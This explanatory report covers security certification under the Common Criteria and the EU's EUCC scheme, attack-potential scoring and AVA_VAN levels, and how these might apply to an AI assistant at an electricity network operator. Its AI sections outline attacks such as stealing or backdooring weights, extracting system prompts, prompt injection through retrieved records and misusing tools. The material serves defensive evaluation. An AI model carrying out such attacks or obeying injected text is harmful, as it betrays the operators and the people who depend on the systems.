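# Security certification of AI systems against skilled attackers

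## What a security certificate claims and what an AI system consists of

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against written requirements, and a second body checks the laboratory's work and then issues a certificate. Buyers rely on certification for products they cannot inspect themselves, such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The main international standard for these evaluations is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged the American criteria of the 1980s (TCSEC), the European criteria of the early 1990s (ITSEC) and a Canadian set. By March 2021, the standard's mutual recognition arrangement had 31 members, 17 of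 which issued their own certificates.

A Common Criteria evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how such evaluations go wrong. Patel performed these evaluations at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so the account is first-hand, but it is one person's, from one national scheme.

Some certificates also claim that the product resists skilled attackers. This claim is based on penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break a system's security and provide evidence of what succeeded.

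### What a certificate covers

A security certificate means only that one version of one product, in one configuration, met the requirements in one document, and that an accredited laboratory checked this by a published method. In Common Criteria terms, the target of evaluation is the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate covers. It can be smaller than what the customer buys, because the applicant may submit only part of a product.

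A security certificate covers only the evaluated version and configuration of a product, and it does not guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities. Patel points out that a vendor can obtain a certificate even if no evaluator examined the product's most-used features, provided those features lay outside the boundary of the target of evaluation. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell that those features were excluded.

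### From the application to the certificate

The EU's version of the procedure is the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) contains its rules, which have applied since 27 February 2025.

An evaluation starts with the applicant, usually the vendor, who writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against whom, and under which assumptions. Sun and colleagues describe its structure. A description of the product comes first, followed by the security problem, which consists of threats, the operating organisation's own security rules, and assumptions about the surroundings. The applicant responds to the problem with security objectives, assigns each one to either the product or its environment, and derives detailed requirements from them. For a device that sends files to a server, one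 threat might be that somebody intercepts the traffic. The matching objective is that the device keeps the files confidential, and an assumption might be that the device stands in a secure room.

An applicant can easily make a certificate cover very little by assigning objectives to the environment. In Patel's example, the applicant declares that a company directory handles authentication, so authentication becomes an assumption that no evaluator tests. One such transfer may be sensible, but many of them leave little to evaluate.

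Common kinds of product often already have a protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for a category of products such as passport chips or payment terminals. The American scheme requires a product to match its profile exactly. Under the EUCC, the applicant can either claim conformity with a certified profile or define the requirements itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the scheme, has an updated list of profiles for products such as passports, tachographs, signature devices, payment terminals and security modules. None of them is for an AI system. Unless a suitable profile exists elsewhere, the vendor of an AI product would set the requirements its own product is evaluated against, and a reader of the certificate would have to judge those requirements as well as the result.

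Once the security target is written, the applicant hands over its evidence, including source code where the evaluation needs it. It also signs commitments, including one that the products it sells under the certificate are strictly identical to the certified one. Evaluators at the testing laboratory (an ITSEF in EU law) then follow the vendor's manuals to set up the product in the evaluated configuration. They run functional tests, search for vulnerabilities and test those that look exploitable.

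Evaluators find mismatches between the documentation and the product at this stage. Patel describes a security target that lists twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption algorithms, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds nine. The evaluator stops testing that requirement until the vendor amends the document, and the amendment reopens the review.

The laboratory records its findings and verdicts in an evaluation technical report. The certification body checks that this report agrees with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standards correctly, then issues the certificate if no objection remains. It also writes a public certification report that lists the tested settings, the assumptions and the assurance level. The EUCC does not allow self-assessment, so a vendor cannot bypass these two bodies.

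The technical report stays unpublished. The security target is now easier to obtain because the 2025 amendment obliges ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish one in English for every EUCC certificate. Vendors may remove proprietary details, but not information readers need to understand the product's security properties. The security target is probably the first document to read when judging what a particular certificate is worth.

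### The three assurance levels

The EUCC falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Cybersecurity Act. Article 52 sets out three assurance levels, and a product's level should match the risk of its intended use.

| Level | Risk that the evaluation should minimise | Minimum evaluation work |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review of the technical documentation |
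| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by people with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities; tests that the security functions work correctly |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same check; tests of the security functions at the state of the art; penetration testing |

Vendors may assess themselves only at "basic", and only where the scheme allows it. The last item in the table's bottom row is the legal basis for every EU certificate at level "high". Its full wording, in Article 52(7), is "an assessment of their resistance to skilled attackers, using penetration testing".

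Where an evaluation activity is "not appropriate", Article 52 of the EU Cybersecurity Act requires a substitute with equivalent effect, but the article does not include a test for equivalence. The Act's definitions also do not cover the term "skilled attacker". The Act leaves these details to individual certification schemes. The EUCC, which issues certificates only at the "substantial" and "high" levels, uses the AVA_VAN level, a Common Criteria grade from 1 to 5 for how deeply evaluators searched for vulnerabilities and how strong an attacker they assumed.

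An assurance level indicates how thoroughly somebody evaluated a product against its stated requirements. Article 2 of the Act states that the level "as such does not measure the security" of the product, so a higher level does not mean a safer product. Sun and colleagues make the same point about the older Common Criteria grades, which run from EAL1 to EAL7. A product with a high grade and few security features may protect a given user worse than a product with a lower grade and the right features. The higher grade favours one product over the other only where their security targets contain the same features. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework*, a web page for the general public, says more loosely that level "high" means the product "passed the highest security tests", and readers who know only that description will expect too much.

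A Commission proposal of January 2026 would replace the Act. The draft in the register of the Council of the European Union extends certification to the "cyber posture" of whole organisations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the proposal would keep three assurance levels.

### The parts of an AI system

The Act's definitions do not exclude AI. The Act defines an "ICT product" as any element, or group of elements, of a network or information system, and a trained model with its software seems to fit. A model that the provider runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet looks like what the Act calls an "ICT service". The Act allows schemes for services, but the EUCC covers only products.

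Suppose a vendor applies for a certificate for an assistant that staff at an electricity network operator use to search maintenance records and open work orders. The example is invented, but the design is ordinary. What could an attacker target?

The central part of an AI system is its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, stored in one or more large files. An attacker might want to copy the weights in order to study the model without limits or supervision. An attacker might also want to alter them so that the assistant passes its tests but misbehaves in a chosen situation.

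The model also works from text that other people supply. It receives the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before any user input. In the example, these might specify which records the assistant may discuss and when it must ask a human before opening an order. An attacker may want to read the system prompt or get the model to disregard it. Retrieved data are the records, manuals, emails or web pages that the software fetches so that the model can answer a question. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can supply text to the model, perhaps without an account on the system.

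Instructions and retrieved data both reach the model as text, and current models have no fully reliable way to distinguish them. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats untrusted text as an instruction. Conventional software has similar problems, but programmers can usually build it so that commands and data stay separate.

Tooling means the functions, connectors and orchestration code through which a model acts. Here it consists of the record search and the function that opens work orders. Tooling largely determines how much harm a manipulated model can do. An assistant that can only search may leak records, but one that can open work orders may send a repair crew to the wrong substation.

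An AI system usually also includes filters, separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Many filters are trained models with their own weights, so adding such a filter gives the evaluator another learned component to examine.

The next component is the serving software, which loads the weights, handles requests and keeps users' conversations separate. It depends on operating systems, chips, cloud accounts, and the administrators' passwords and keys. Little of this layer is specific to AI, and ordinary security testing applies to it. It matters just as much, because an intruder with an administrator's credentials might steal the weights without sending the model a prompt.

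The boundary of the target of evaluation is therefore a serious decision. The vendor could draw it around the serving software and the filters, and declare the weights and the maintenance records to be part of the environment. The resulting certificate would be accurate but of very little use to the network operator. A wider boundary can stall the evaluation. As Patel notes, an applicant who includes a component it does not control must still produce evidence about that component, and the evaluation stops if the applicant cannot. Many AI vendors could face this problem because their products run on another company's model, whose training they never saw.

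Even with a sensible boundary, the requirements are hard to write. Common Criteria testing against a protection profile works from lists of specific algorithms, protocol versions and key sizes, each with a prescribed test. Patel objects that a machine-learning component has no such list. Its behaviour is a learned function, its version changes whenever the weights change, and people discover its typical failures rather than specify them in advance. Patel leaves open what a security requirement for even a simple classifier should contain. The objection applies most strongly to the model itself. An evaluator can list and check tooling permissions, account controls and the separation of users in the familiar way, so a certificate for an AI system would probably rest on firm evidence for some parts and much weaker evidence for others.

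### Attacks on a system and attacks with its help

A security certificate concerns attacks on the AI system itself, such as attempts to steal the weights, extract the maintenance records or make the assistant open an order that its operator never wanted. People use terms like "red teaming" and "cyber evaluation" both for testing a system against these attacks and for a different exercise, measuring whether a model can help someone attack third parties, for instance by finding flaws in their software.

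Penetration testing of an AI product reveals little about the model's hacking abilities, and vice versa. A small model that cannot hack may still disclose every record it can access, while a model that is highly skilled at hacking may run inside a well-defended system. The two kinds of testing overlap where a model refuses dangerous requests. If the security target lists that refusal among the properties the product must maintain, a tester who bypasses it has broken the system. Penetration testing does not establish how much the model's answer would help a criminal, because that depends on the model's abilities.

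## How resistance to a skilled attacker is defined and scored

The Cybersecurity Act refers to "skilled attackers" without defining them. The EUCC defines them using attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook that evaluators follow, contains the scoring rules. It is also an international standard (ISO/IEC 18045).

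Evaluators score each attack on the product by estimating how much time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it would take, and adding up the points. The product fails if a working attack scores too low for the AVA_VAN level the vendor claimed. In a certificate, "resistant to skilled attackers" therefore means that the laboratory found no working attack that scored below a certain number of points.

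### The five factors

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; each further month raises the score, to 7, 10, 13, 15 and then 17 at half a year; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
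| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not feasible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers the whole effort, from suspecting that a weakness exists to carrying out the attack. Common Criteria versions before 3.1 separated an identification phase from an exploitation phase, but the general method no longer does, according to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, a guide for European evaluators.

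Expertise means general skill, independent of the particular product. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and protocols and can devise new attacks. Several proficient people still count as "proficient". Evaluators may choose "multiple experts" only if different steps of the attack need experts from strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

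The score for knowledge of the product depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attack requires. "Restricted" information is what the developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. "Sensitive" information stays within particular teams, and only a few named individuals have "critical" information. If a product is built on public source code, even knowledge of its design may score 0.

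The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attack needs, and so how likely the attacker is to be noticed. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. "Moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and anything above that is "difficult". The number of copies matters mostly for hardware, because an attempt may destroy the device. If the necessary access is impossible, evaluators treat the attack as infeasible and do not score it. The methodology gives the example of an attack that takes two weeks to find a key that changes every week.

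Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can readily download. Specialised equipment, such as a few hundred linked computers or an extensive attack program, takes some effort to acquire or write. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, controlled or very expensive.

In many attacks, an attacker can trade one factor for another. For example, a better-equipped attacker may need less time. The evaluator then uses the successful combination with the lowest total score.

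The score measures total effort by adding up factors such as time, expertise and equipment, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an attack requires skill. An attack that takes a layman seven months with ordinary tools, public information and unlimited access scores 19. An attack that takes experts from two fields two weeks with bespoke equipment scores 17 if it needs no special knowledge or access.

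The methodology describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. According to the methodology, this is because motivation rarely translates into a probability of attack and the value of an asset is subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when the vendor decides which attackers the product should withstand and chooses an AVA_VAN level to match.

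### From points to AVA_VAN levels

Evaluators first list the possible attack scenarios for the product in its intended environment. They analyse each one on paper and calculate its score where the answer is not obvious. Where necessary, they run a penetration test to confirm or refute the analysis. They then compare the score of each successful attack with the level the vendor claimed. The product fails if even one of these attacks scores too low for that level.

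The methodology sorts the scores into five bands: Basic (0 to 9 points), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product must withstand every attack in the band for its AVA_VAN level and in the bands below it. The right-hand column of the next table shows how the European Commission assigned the five AVA_VAN levels to the two EUCC assurance levels.

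| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score that a working attack may have | EUCC assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | High |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | High |
| 5 | High | 25 | High |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but AVA_VAN.2 requires a deeper search for flaws. The evaluator surveys public sources at both levels and also analyses the product independently at AVA_VAN.2. Moving up the full scale raises both the strength of the assumed attacker and the depth of the search. Depth matters because evaluators can score only the attacks they think of.

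The result also depends on the surroundings that the vendor describes in the security target. The methodology gives the example of a flaw that takes two weeks at the device to exploit, on a site where regular patrols would catch the attacker before then. The evaluator treats the flaw as not exploitable, although it remains in the product. This reasoning does not apply if attackers can reach the product over a network, and the verdict does not hold for a buyer whose site has no patrols.

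### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway, the software through which a network operator's engineers log in to substations. The evaluators estimate the effort as follows:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents that the vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
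| Window of opportunity | Two weeks of access to a running gateway | 4 |
| Equipment | An extensive program written for the purpose | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** |

If no working attack scores lower than this one's 21, the gateway passes AVA_VAN.4, where the minimum is 20, but fails AVA_VAN.5, where the minimum is 25. The methodology also uses a total of 21 to illustrate a product that fails AVA_VAN.5.

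The vendor could fix the flaw and try again, or it could claim AVA_VAN.4 instead. In the second case, the gateway can receive a certificate at level "high" even though the laboratory knows a way to break it. Common Criteria evaluators call such a flaw a residual vulnerability. The certificate means only that exploiting the flaw takes more effort than the assumed attacker has available.

The rating depends only on the working attack with the lowest score. If the laboratory also found a 12-point attack on the gateway, the product would drop to AVA_VAN.2 and lose the "high" label, however strong its other defences were. The Common Criteria methodology also warns that several vulnerabilities may each suggest high resistance but justify a lower rating when combined.

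The total of 21 also applies to the first attacker, who has to discover the flaw and build the tool. If someone publishes that tool, an attack by a proficient person with a day to spare and easy access might score only 4 points. According to the methodology, freely distributed tools let people with little expertise carry out demanding attacks. This matters especially when scoring attacks on AI models, because users can freely copy and share a successful prompt.

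### Whether AVA_VAN.3 matches the legal level "high"

The Act defines level "high" by resistance to attackers with "significant skills and resources", and "substantial" by resistance to attackers with "limited" ones. AVA_VAN.3 counts as "high", although it assumes an attacker rated only "enhanced-basic" in the Common Criteria, who may not have significant skills and resources.

ENISA's *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), the consultation draft of the EUCC, explains why the agency set the threshold for "high" at AVA_VAN.3. The draft associates that level with 14 to 19 points. It describes an attacker who is either an expert with specialised equipment or a proficient person with bespoke equipment, and either combination scores 10 points. The attacker works for more than one month, which adds 7 points, for a total of 17. ENISA concluded that a product able to resist such an attacker satisfies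 the Act's description of "high".

The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the conclusion. ENISA's attacker has 17 points, which is in the Moderate band (14 to 19), and AVA_VAN.3 does not require resistance to Moderate attackers. If a 17-point attack succeeded against a product, the product would still pass AVA_VAN.3 and would not fail until AVA_VAN.4.

AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance to attacks that score up to 13 points. An attack by an expert with specialised equipment, public information, easy access and two weeks to work scores exactly 13, so the product must resist it. If the same expert needs a month, the attack scores 15 and the product does not have to resist it. This expert has "significant skills" in any ordinary sense, but the claim that they have "significant resources" is much harder to defend, since well-funded groups can spend far longer than two weeks on a target they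 care about.

ENISA's second argument is stronger. At AVA_VAN.3, evaluators study the product's design and implementation, including sensitive information that a real attacker should not have, and they need considerable skill themselves. This goes well beyond the check for publicly known vulnerabilities that the Act requires at "substantial". An assurance level under the Act partly reflects how rigorous the evaluation is, and on that reading AVA_VAN.3 belongs with the levels above it.

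Moving AVA_VAN.3 down to "substantial" would not produce a clean fit either, because an expert with specialised equipment hardly has "limited skills". The two legal descriptions are simply too coarse for a scale with four kinds of attacker. The move would also put "high" out of reach for most types of product, because the EUCC restricts AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 to three situations:

- The product belongs to a technical domain, a group of similar products with its own evaluation documents. According to the European Union's EUCC regulation, two are in wide use at these levels. They cover smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes, meaning protective enclosures.
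- The product falls under a listed protection profile that includes AVA_VAN.4 or 5, and the laboratory follows the evaluation method specified for that profile.
- Neither route is available or likely to become available soon, and the national cybersecurity authority approves an exception together with the evaluation method.

An AI system fits neither domain, and the Commission's updated list has no protection profile for AI systems. Without an exception, the best EUCC certificate an AI product could obtain today is therefore "high" at AVA_VAN.3. A product could hold that certificate even if an attack rated at 14 points worked against it.

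The EUCC's label must show the AVA_VAN level as well as the word "high", so buyers can distinguish between "high" products certified at different levels. The European Union also expects applicants to document the product's intended use and risks so that assessors can judge whether the chosen level is suitable. A buyer who needs protection from patient, well-funded attackers should rely on the AVA_VAN level rather than the word "high".

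### How much depends on the evaluator's judgement

One criticism of attack potential is that its points are less objective than they look. Two competent evaluators might agree on every fact about an attack and still choose different rows of the scoring table.

The Common Criteria methodology acknowledges much of this, describing its values as "not mathematically proven" and its table as a guide. Evaluators may choose intermediate values near a boundary and may justify a different rating when an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence. The national authority that oversees the evaluation can also prescribe another method.

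In the gateway example, changing the rating in one row can change the outcome. The evaluators classed the vendor's documents as "restricted" because other companies receive them under a non-disclosure agreement. If the attack depends on a detail that only one team at the vendor knows, the knowledge is "sensitive", the total rises from 21 to 25, and the product passes AVA_VAN.5. If the documents have leaked onto the internet, the knowledge is "public", the total falls to 18, and the product fails AVA_VAN.4. Evaluators might also disagree about whether the attacker is "expert" or "proficient", and a rating of "proficient" would likewise lower the total from 21 to 18.

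Even the methodology's own worked example, a login code of at least four digits at unguarded terminals, is hard to reproduce. In the worst case the code has four digits, and since no digit may repeat, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Removing 14 forbidden sequences leaves 5,026, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so the average attack takes about 42 hours.

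The methodology scores this attack at 1 point, apparently for the time alone. But it also describes access to the terminal as "easy", which adds another point in its table. "Easy" covers less than a day of access, so a strict reader might choose "moderate" and arrive at 5. The example places the total below the Basic band, although that band starts at 0 in the methodology's table. These discrepancies don't change the verdict, because a product fails every level if an attack below 10 points works. But near a threshold, a four-point difference could decide which certificate a product receives.

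Certification schemes address the objection in two main ways. First, the certification body reviews each laboratory's verdicts and sees the work of more than one laboratory. Second, evaluators share detailed rating guidance for the types of product that most often need AVA_VAN.4 or 5. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) interprets the general method for devices such as tachographs, which record driving time in lorries. It draws on evaluation experience and industry contributions. An evaluator rating an attack that measures a device's power consumption can therefore consult guidance written for that kind of attack.

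Software has less of this guidance. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe how the testing laboratory of Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications dealt with this problem when testing a component of a remote signing service, which checks that the right person has authorised an electronic signature. The component's protection profile required AVA_VAN.5 but gave no detailed method for developing tests at that level, and the laboratory found no commonly recognised catalogue of attacks on software.

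The laboratory adopted a set of factors from a French certification scheme for software, CSPN. The French factors correspond closely to the five in the Common Criteria, but they reduce equipment to two levels, standard and specialised software tools. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec published the score for one of their penetration tests, in which they tried to obtain a signature for an unauthenticated request:

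| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 7 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical (source code) | 11 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised software | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29** |

The total is above 25, so they concluded that the test was demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5. As a check, they rated the same attack with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for the severity of software flaws. The attack complexity rating was also "high". They regard this agreement as proof that the method is correct and verifiable.

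That claim seems too strong. Attack complexity in CVSS has only two values, low and high, so it could not distinguish a score of 29 from one of 21. Both ratings also concern a single attack, and the laboratory that produced them was seeking authorisation at the time to evaluate products at level "high".

The most debatable entry is the 11 points for knowledge, which Andrukiewicz and Krawiec justify by the evaluators' review of the source code. Evaluators have the code because the vendor must hand it over as evidence, which doesn't show that an attacker would need it. If someone could find the same weakness without the code, the 11 points would not apply and the total would be 18, well short of AVA_VAN.5.

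An AVA_VAN.5 product must withstand all attacks that score below 25 points. Testing it against a 29-point attack does not show whether it meets that requirement, whether the attack succeeds or fails, so evaluators still have to search for attacks below 25 points.

The Polish method still improves on an unexplained verdict. Because the laboratory published each rating with its reason, an outsider can identify the 11 points as the weak spot and dispute them. Answering the objection properly would require several laboratories to score the same attacks independently and compare their results. A published table makes that comparison possible, but it does not show that the laboratories would agree.

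### What IEC 62443 and FIPS 140-3 measure instead

Two other security standards have scales from 1 to 4 that readers can easily mistake for AVA_VAN levels. IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in power stations and factories. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and hold keys. A reference list in European Union legislation names FIPS 140-3 alongside the EUCC, so suppliers may well come across both.

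| Level | IEC 62443: the attacker in view | FIPS 140-3: typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | Approved cryptography; production-grade components |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Visible evidence of tampering; logins based on roles |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation | Detection of tampering and a response to it; logins based on individual identity |
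| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation | A complete protective envelope; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; multi-factor login |

The IEC levels look more like a scale of attackers than the Common Criteria's points do. They describe attackers in words, like the classes that the research institute RAND uses for thieves of model weights, and they include motivation. But assessors assign a level by checking for a list of security functions, which grows from one level to the next, rather than by finding the easiest attack. For human users, level 3 adds multi-factor login over untrusted networks, and level 4 extends it to all networks. The IEC level therefore indicates which defences are present, on the assumption that they suit a certain kind of attacker.

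IEC 62443 applies its levels to installations as well as products. A plant's owner sets a target level for each zone of the network, suppliers state what level their products can support, and assessors determine what level the finished installation achieves. The network operator in the earlier example could use these levels to decide how well to protect the zone where its AI assistant runs. An AVA_VAN level would not help with this, because it applies to one product in one configuration.

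FIPS 140-3 has no comparable description of an attacker at each level. Laboratories check a module against requirements in eleven areas, including physical security, authentication and key handling, and the module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any of them. A module at level 4 has far stronger physical protection than one at level 1, but the level does not measure how many weeks or experts an attack would take.

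The three scales therefore cannot be reliably converted into one another. A control system with every function on the IEC list for level 4 could still contain a programming error that an expert can exploit in a week. With standard equipment, public information and easy access, that attack would score 8 points, and the system would fail even AVA_VAN.1. A tender that specifies "level 3" without naming the standard could mean resistance to attacks of up to 13 points, a list of functions for industrial systems, or a cryptographic module that reacts when someone opens its case.

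## What testing the schemes require and how well it has worked

Evaluators can score only the attacks that someone has thought of, so most of a vulnerability analysis is a search for attacks. The five AVA_VAN levels differ in what evaluators must search and how systematically they search it.

### The evaluator's steps at each level

Evaluators first check that they have the right product. According to the evaluation methodology on the Common Criteria Portal, the product's reference must match the one in the security target, and the test configuration must be consistent with that document. For example, if the vendor assumes in the security target that the product connects to a network at a single point, the test set-up should also connect it at a single point.

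The vulnerability analysis then has up to four steps:

1. Evaluators search public sources, such as vulnerability databases and research papers, for known flaws in the product, its components and similar products.
2. They study the vendor's documents and, from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, its source code, looking for flaws that nobody has published.
3. They treat each suspected flaw as a hypothesis. Unless the product's intended surroundings rule the attack out, they run a penetration test to see whether it works.
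4. They score the attacks that work and give a verdict for the level the vendor claimed.

In the gateway example, evaluators might read in the design documents that two components share the job of checking a user's rights, and suspect that in some situations neither one checks them. To test this, they would try to open a session that the rules forbid. A Common Criteria penetration test is a series of targeted experiments like this, so its quality depends heavily on the list of hypotheses.

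| Level | Name in the standard | What evaluators search | How they search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Vulnerability survey | Public sources | They look up known flaws |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Vulnerability analysis | Also the manuals, interface specification, design and security architecture | They note suspected flaws as they read |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused vulnerability analysis | Also the source code or its hardware equivalent | They concentrate on areas that look weak |
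| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical vulnerability analysis | The same material | They plan the analysis and work through the material systematically |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | The same material | As at AVA_VAN.4, but against a stronger attacker |

The biggest change in evidence comes at AVA_VAN.3, where evaluators start to read source code. Above that level they get no new kind of material, but they must search it more thoroughly. Under the European Commission's regulation on the EUCC, laboratories must also apply the other Common Criteria requirements on which the chosen AVA_VAN level depends, which is how they get the design documents and code.

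Written instructions can help evaluators search for weaknesses, but they do not fully cover the most demanding evaluations. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2012) on analysing software uses two public catalogues, one of common weaknesses (CWE) and one of common attack patterns (CAPEC). An evaluator can check which entries might apply to the product. However, the report does not define what the evaluator should do for certain high-assurance requirements. Similarly, the general methodology refers evaluators to their national scheme for its deepest grade of functional testing.

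Sweden's national certification body is part of FMV, the defence procurement agency. FMV requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities (known flaws that a certified product may keep) only if exploiting them takes an attack potential one band above what the product must resist. For AVA_VAN.2, that band is Enhanced-Basic. FMV reasons that evaluators typically won't recognise flaws that take far more effort to exploit. That is probably true, but it means that the absence of harder attacks from a report is not evidence that there are none.

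### Whether an AI system can reach AVA_VAN.4 or 5

Article 7(3) of the EUCC regulation restricts AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 to listed technical domains, listed protection profiles and approved exceptions. One reason, according to the preamble, is that technical domains help laboratories evaluate similar products in the same way.

The lists that the European Commission adopted in December 2025 do not cover AI systems. Annex II, which sets out the protection profiles for AVA_VAN.4 and 5, has only two entries, both for remote electronic signatures. One covers devices that sign on a server, and the other covers the cryptographic modules that trust service providers use. A heading for further profiles has nothing under it.

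Annex III is longer, but it only recommends profiles. The entry closest to AI is a profile for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read. An AI vendor might use one to protect a model's weights while the model runs. The profile would cover the protected area, but not the behaviour of the model inside it.

A vendor could also build on a certified component, for instance by keeping the key that encrypts its weights in a hardware security module certified at AVA_VAN.5. This might well make the weights harder to steal, but it would do nothing against prompt injection, and the module's certificate would not cover the AI product around it.

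The remaining route is an exception, and the laboratory or certification body has to justify the request to the national cybersecurity authority and propose an evaluation method, which the authority can approve or amend. Nobody may issue the certificate while the authority decides. The authority also reports the case to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, a body of national representatives, and must take the utmost account of any opinion the group gives.

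The hardest part for an AI vendor would probably be the evaluation method, since somebody would have to write one that is credible for attackers of this strength. The exception is also available only if a suitable domain or profile is "unlikely in the foreseeable future". If an official group started work on a protection profile for AI systems, it would help vendors in the long run but could weaken the case for an exception until the profile was ready.

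### Fixed-time evaluations, threat-led tests and cloud authorisations

Common Criteria evaluations are slow partly because the laboratory has to examine so much evidence. Other schemes limit the evaluation time, test a live organisation instead of a product, or make the penetration test one part of a wider authorisation.

| Design | Duration | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPN (France) | About 25 person-days, plus 10 if the product contains cryptography | One product | Certificate |
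| BSZ (Germany) | A budget fixed in advance, depending on the product's complexity | One product | Certificate |
| EN 17640 (European standard) | Each scheme that uses the standard sets its own | One product | A verdict on which a scheme can base a certificate |
| TIBER-EU and DORA (EU financial sector) | At least 12 weeks of active attack; under DORA, normally every three years | Live systems behind an organisation's critical functions | Test reports, a remediation plan and an attestation that the test followed the rules |
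| CBEST (UK financial sector) | Several months | Live systems behind a firm's important services | Test reports and a remediation plan, which supervisors follow up |
| FedRAMP (US government cloud services) | No fixed length; normally repeated every year | One cloud service | A report that feeds into an authorisation decision, and a plan for fixing the findings |

In a fixed-time evaluation, the laboratory knows from the start how many days it has and spends them on the attacks that look most promising. The vendor gets a predictable price and has to write much less documentation. However, the time limit weakens the evidence that the evaluation provides. Two evaluators would use up 25 person-days in two and a half working weeks, so their failure to break the product is poor evidence that it would withstand an attacker willing to spend six months on it. EN 17640 eases this trade-off by letting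 each scheme choose its own tasks, from a review of known vulnerabilities up to penetration testing, and how long they last.

Threat-led tests begin with research into the attackers who are likely to target an organisation. The testers turn this research into scenarios and carry them out against live systems. Only a small group inside the organisation knows about the test, so it also measures whether the defenders notice an intrusion and how they respond. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the events together, and the organisation plans its repairs. DORA makes these tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for running them, and CBEST is the Bank of England's.

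The attestation at the end of a DORA test confirms that the organisation carried out the test properly. A bank can receive one even if the testers broke into everything they targeted, so the attestation does not show that the bank can resist attack.

FedRAMP is closer to product certification because it concerns a defined service. Under the programme's Revision 5 rules, an independent assessor uses prescribed attack routes, such as from one customer's account into another's, to test services with a moderate or high potential impact. A government agency then weighs the results with the rest of the security assessment. It can accept a service with unresolved findings if the provider has a credible plan to fix them.

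A fixed-time evaluation could examine the electricity network operator's AI assistant as the vendor ships it. A threat-led test could show whether an intruder who had taken over the assistant could then reach the systems that control the grid, and whether anyone in the control room would notice. DORA does not apply to electricity companies, but an operator could commission a similar test voluntarily.

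### Vulnerabilities in certified products

The effectiveness of certification is hard to measure because attackers do not usually announce the products they failed to break. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, instead studied the flaws found in certified products. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, along with the security targets, certification reports and maintenance reports. Their software matched each product's name, vendor and version against the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% correct.

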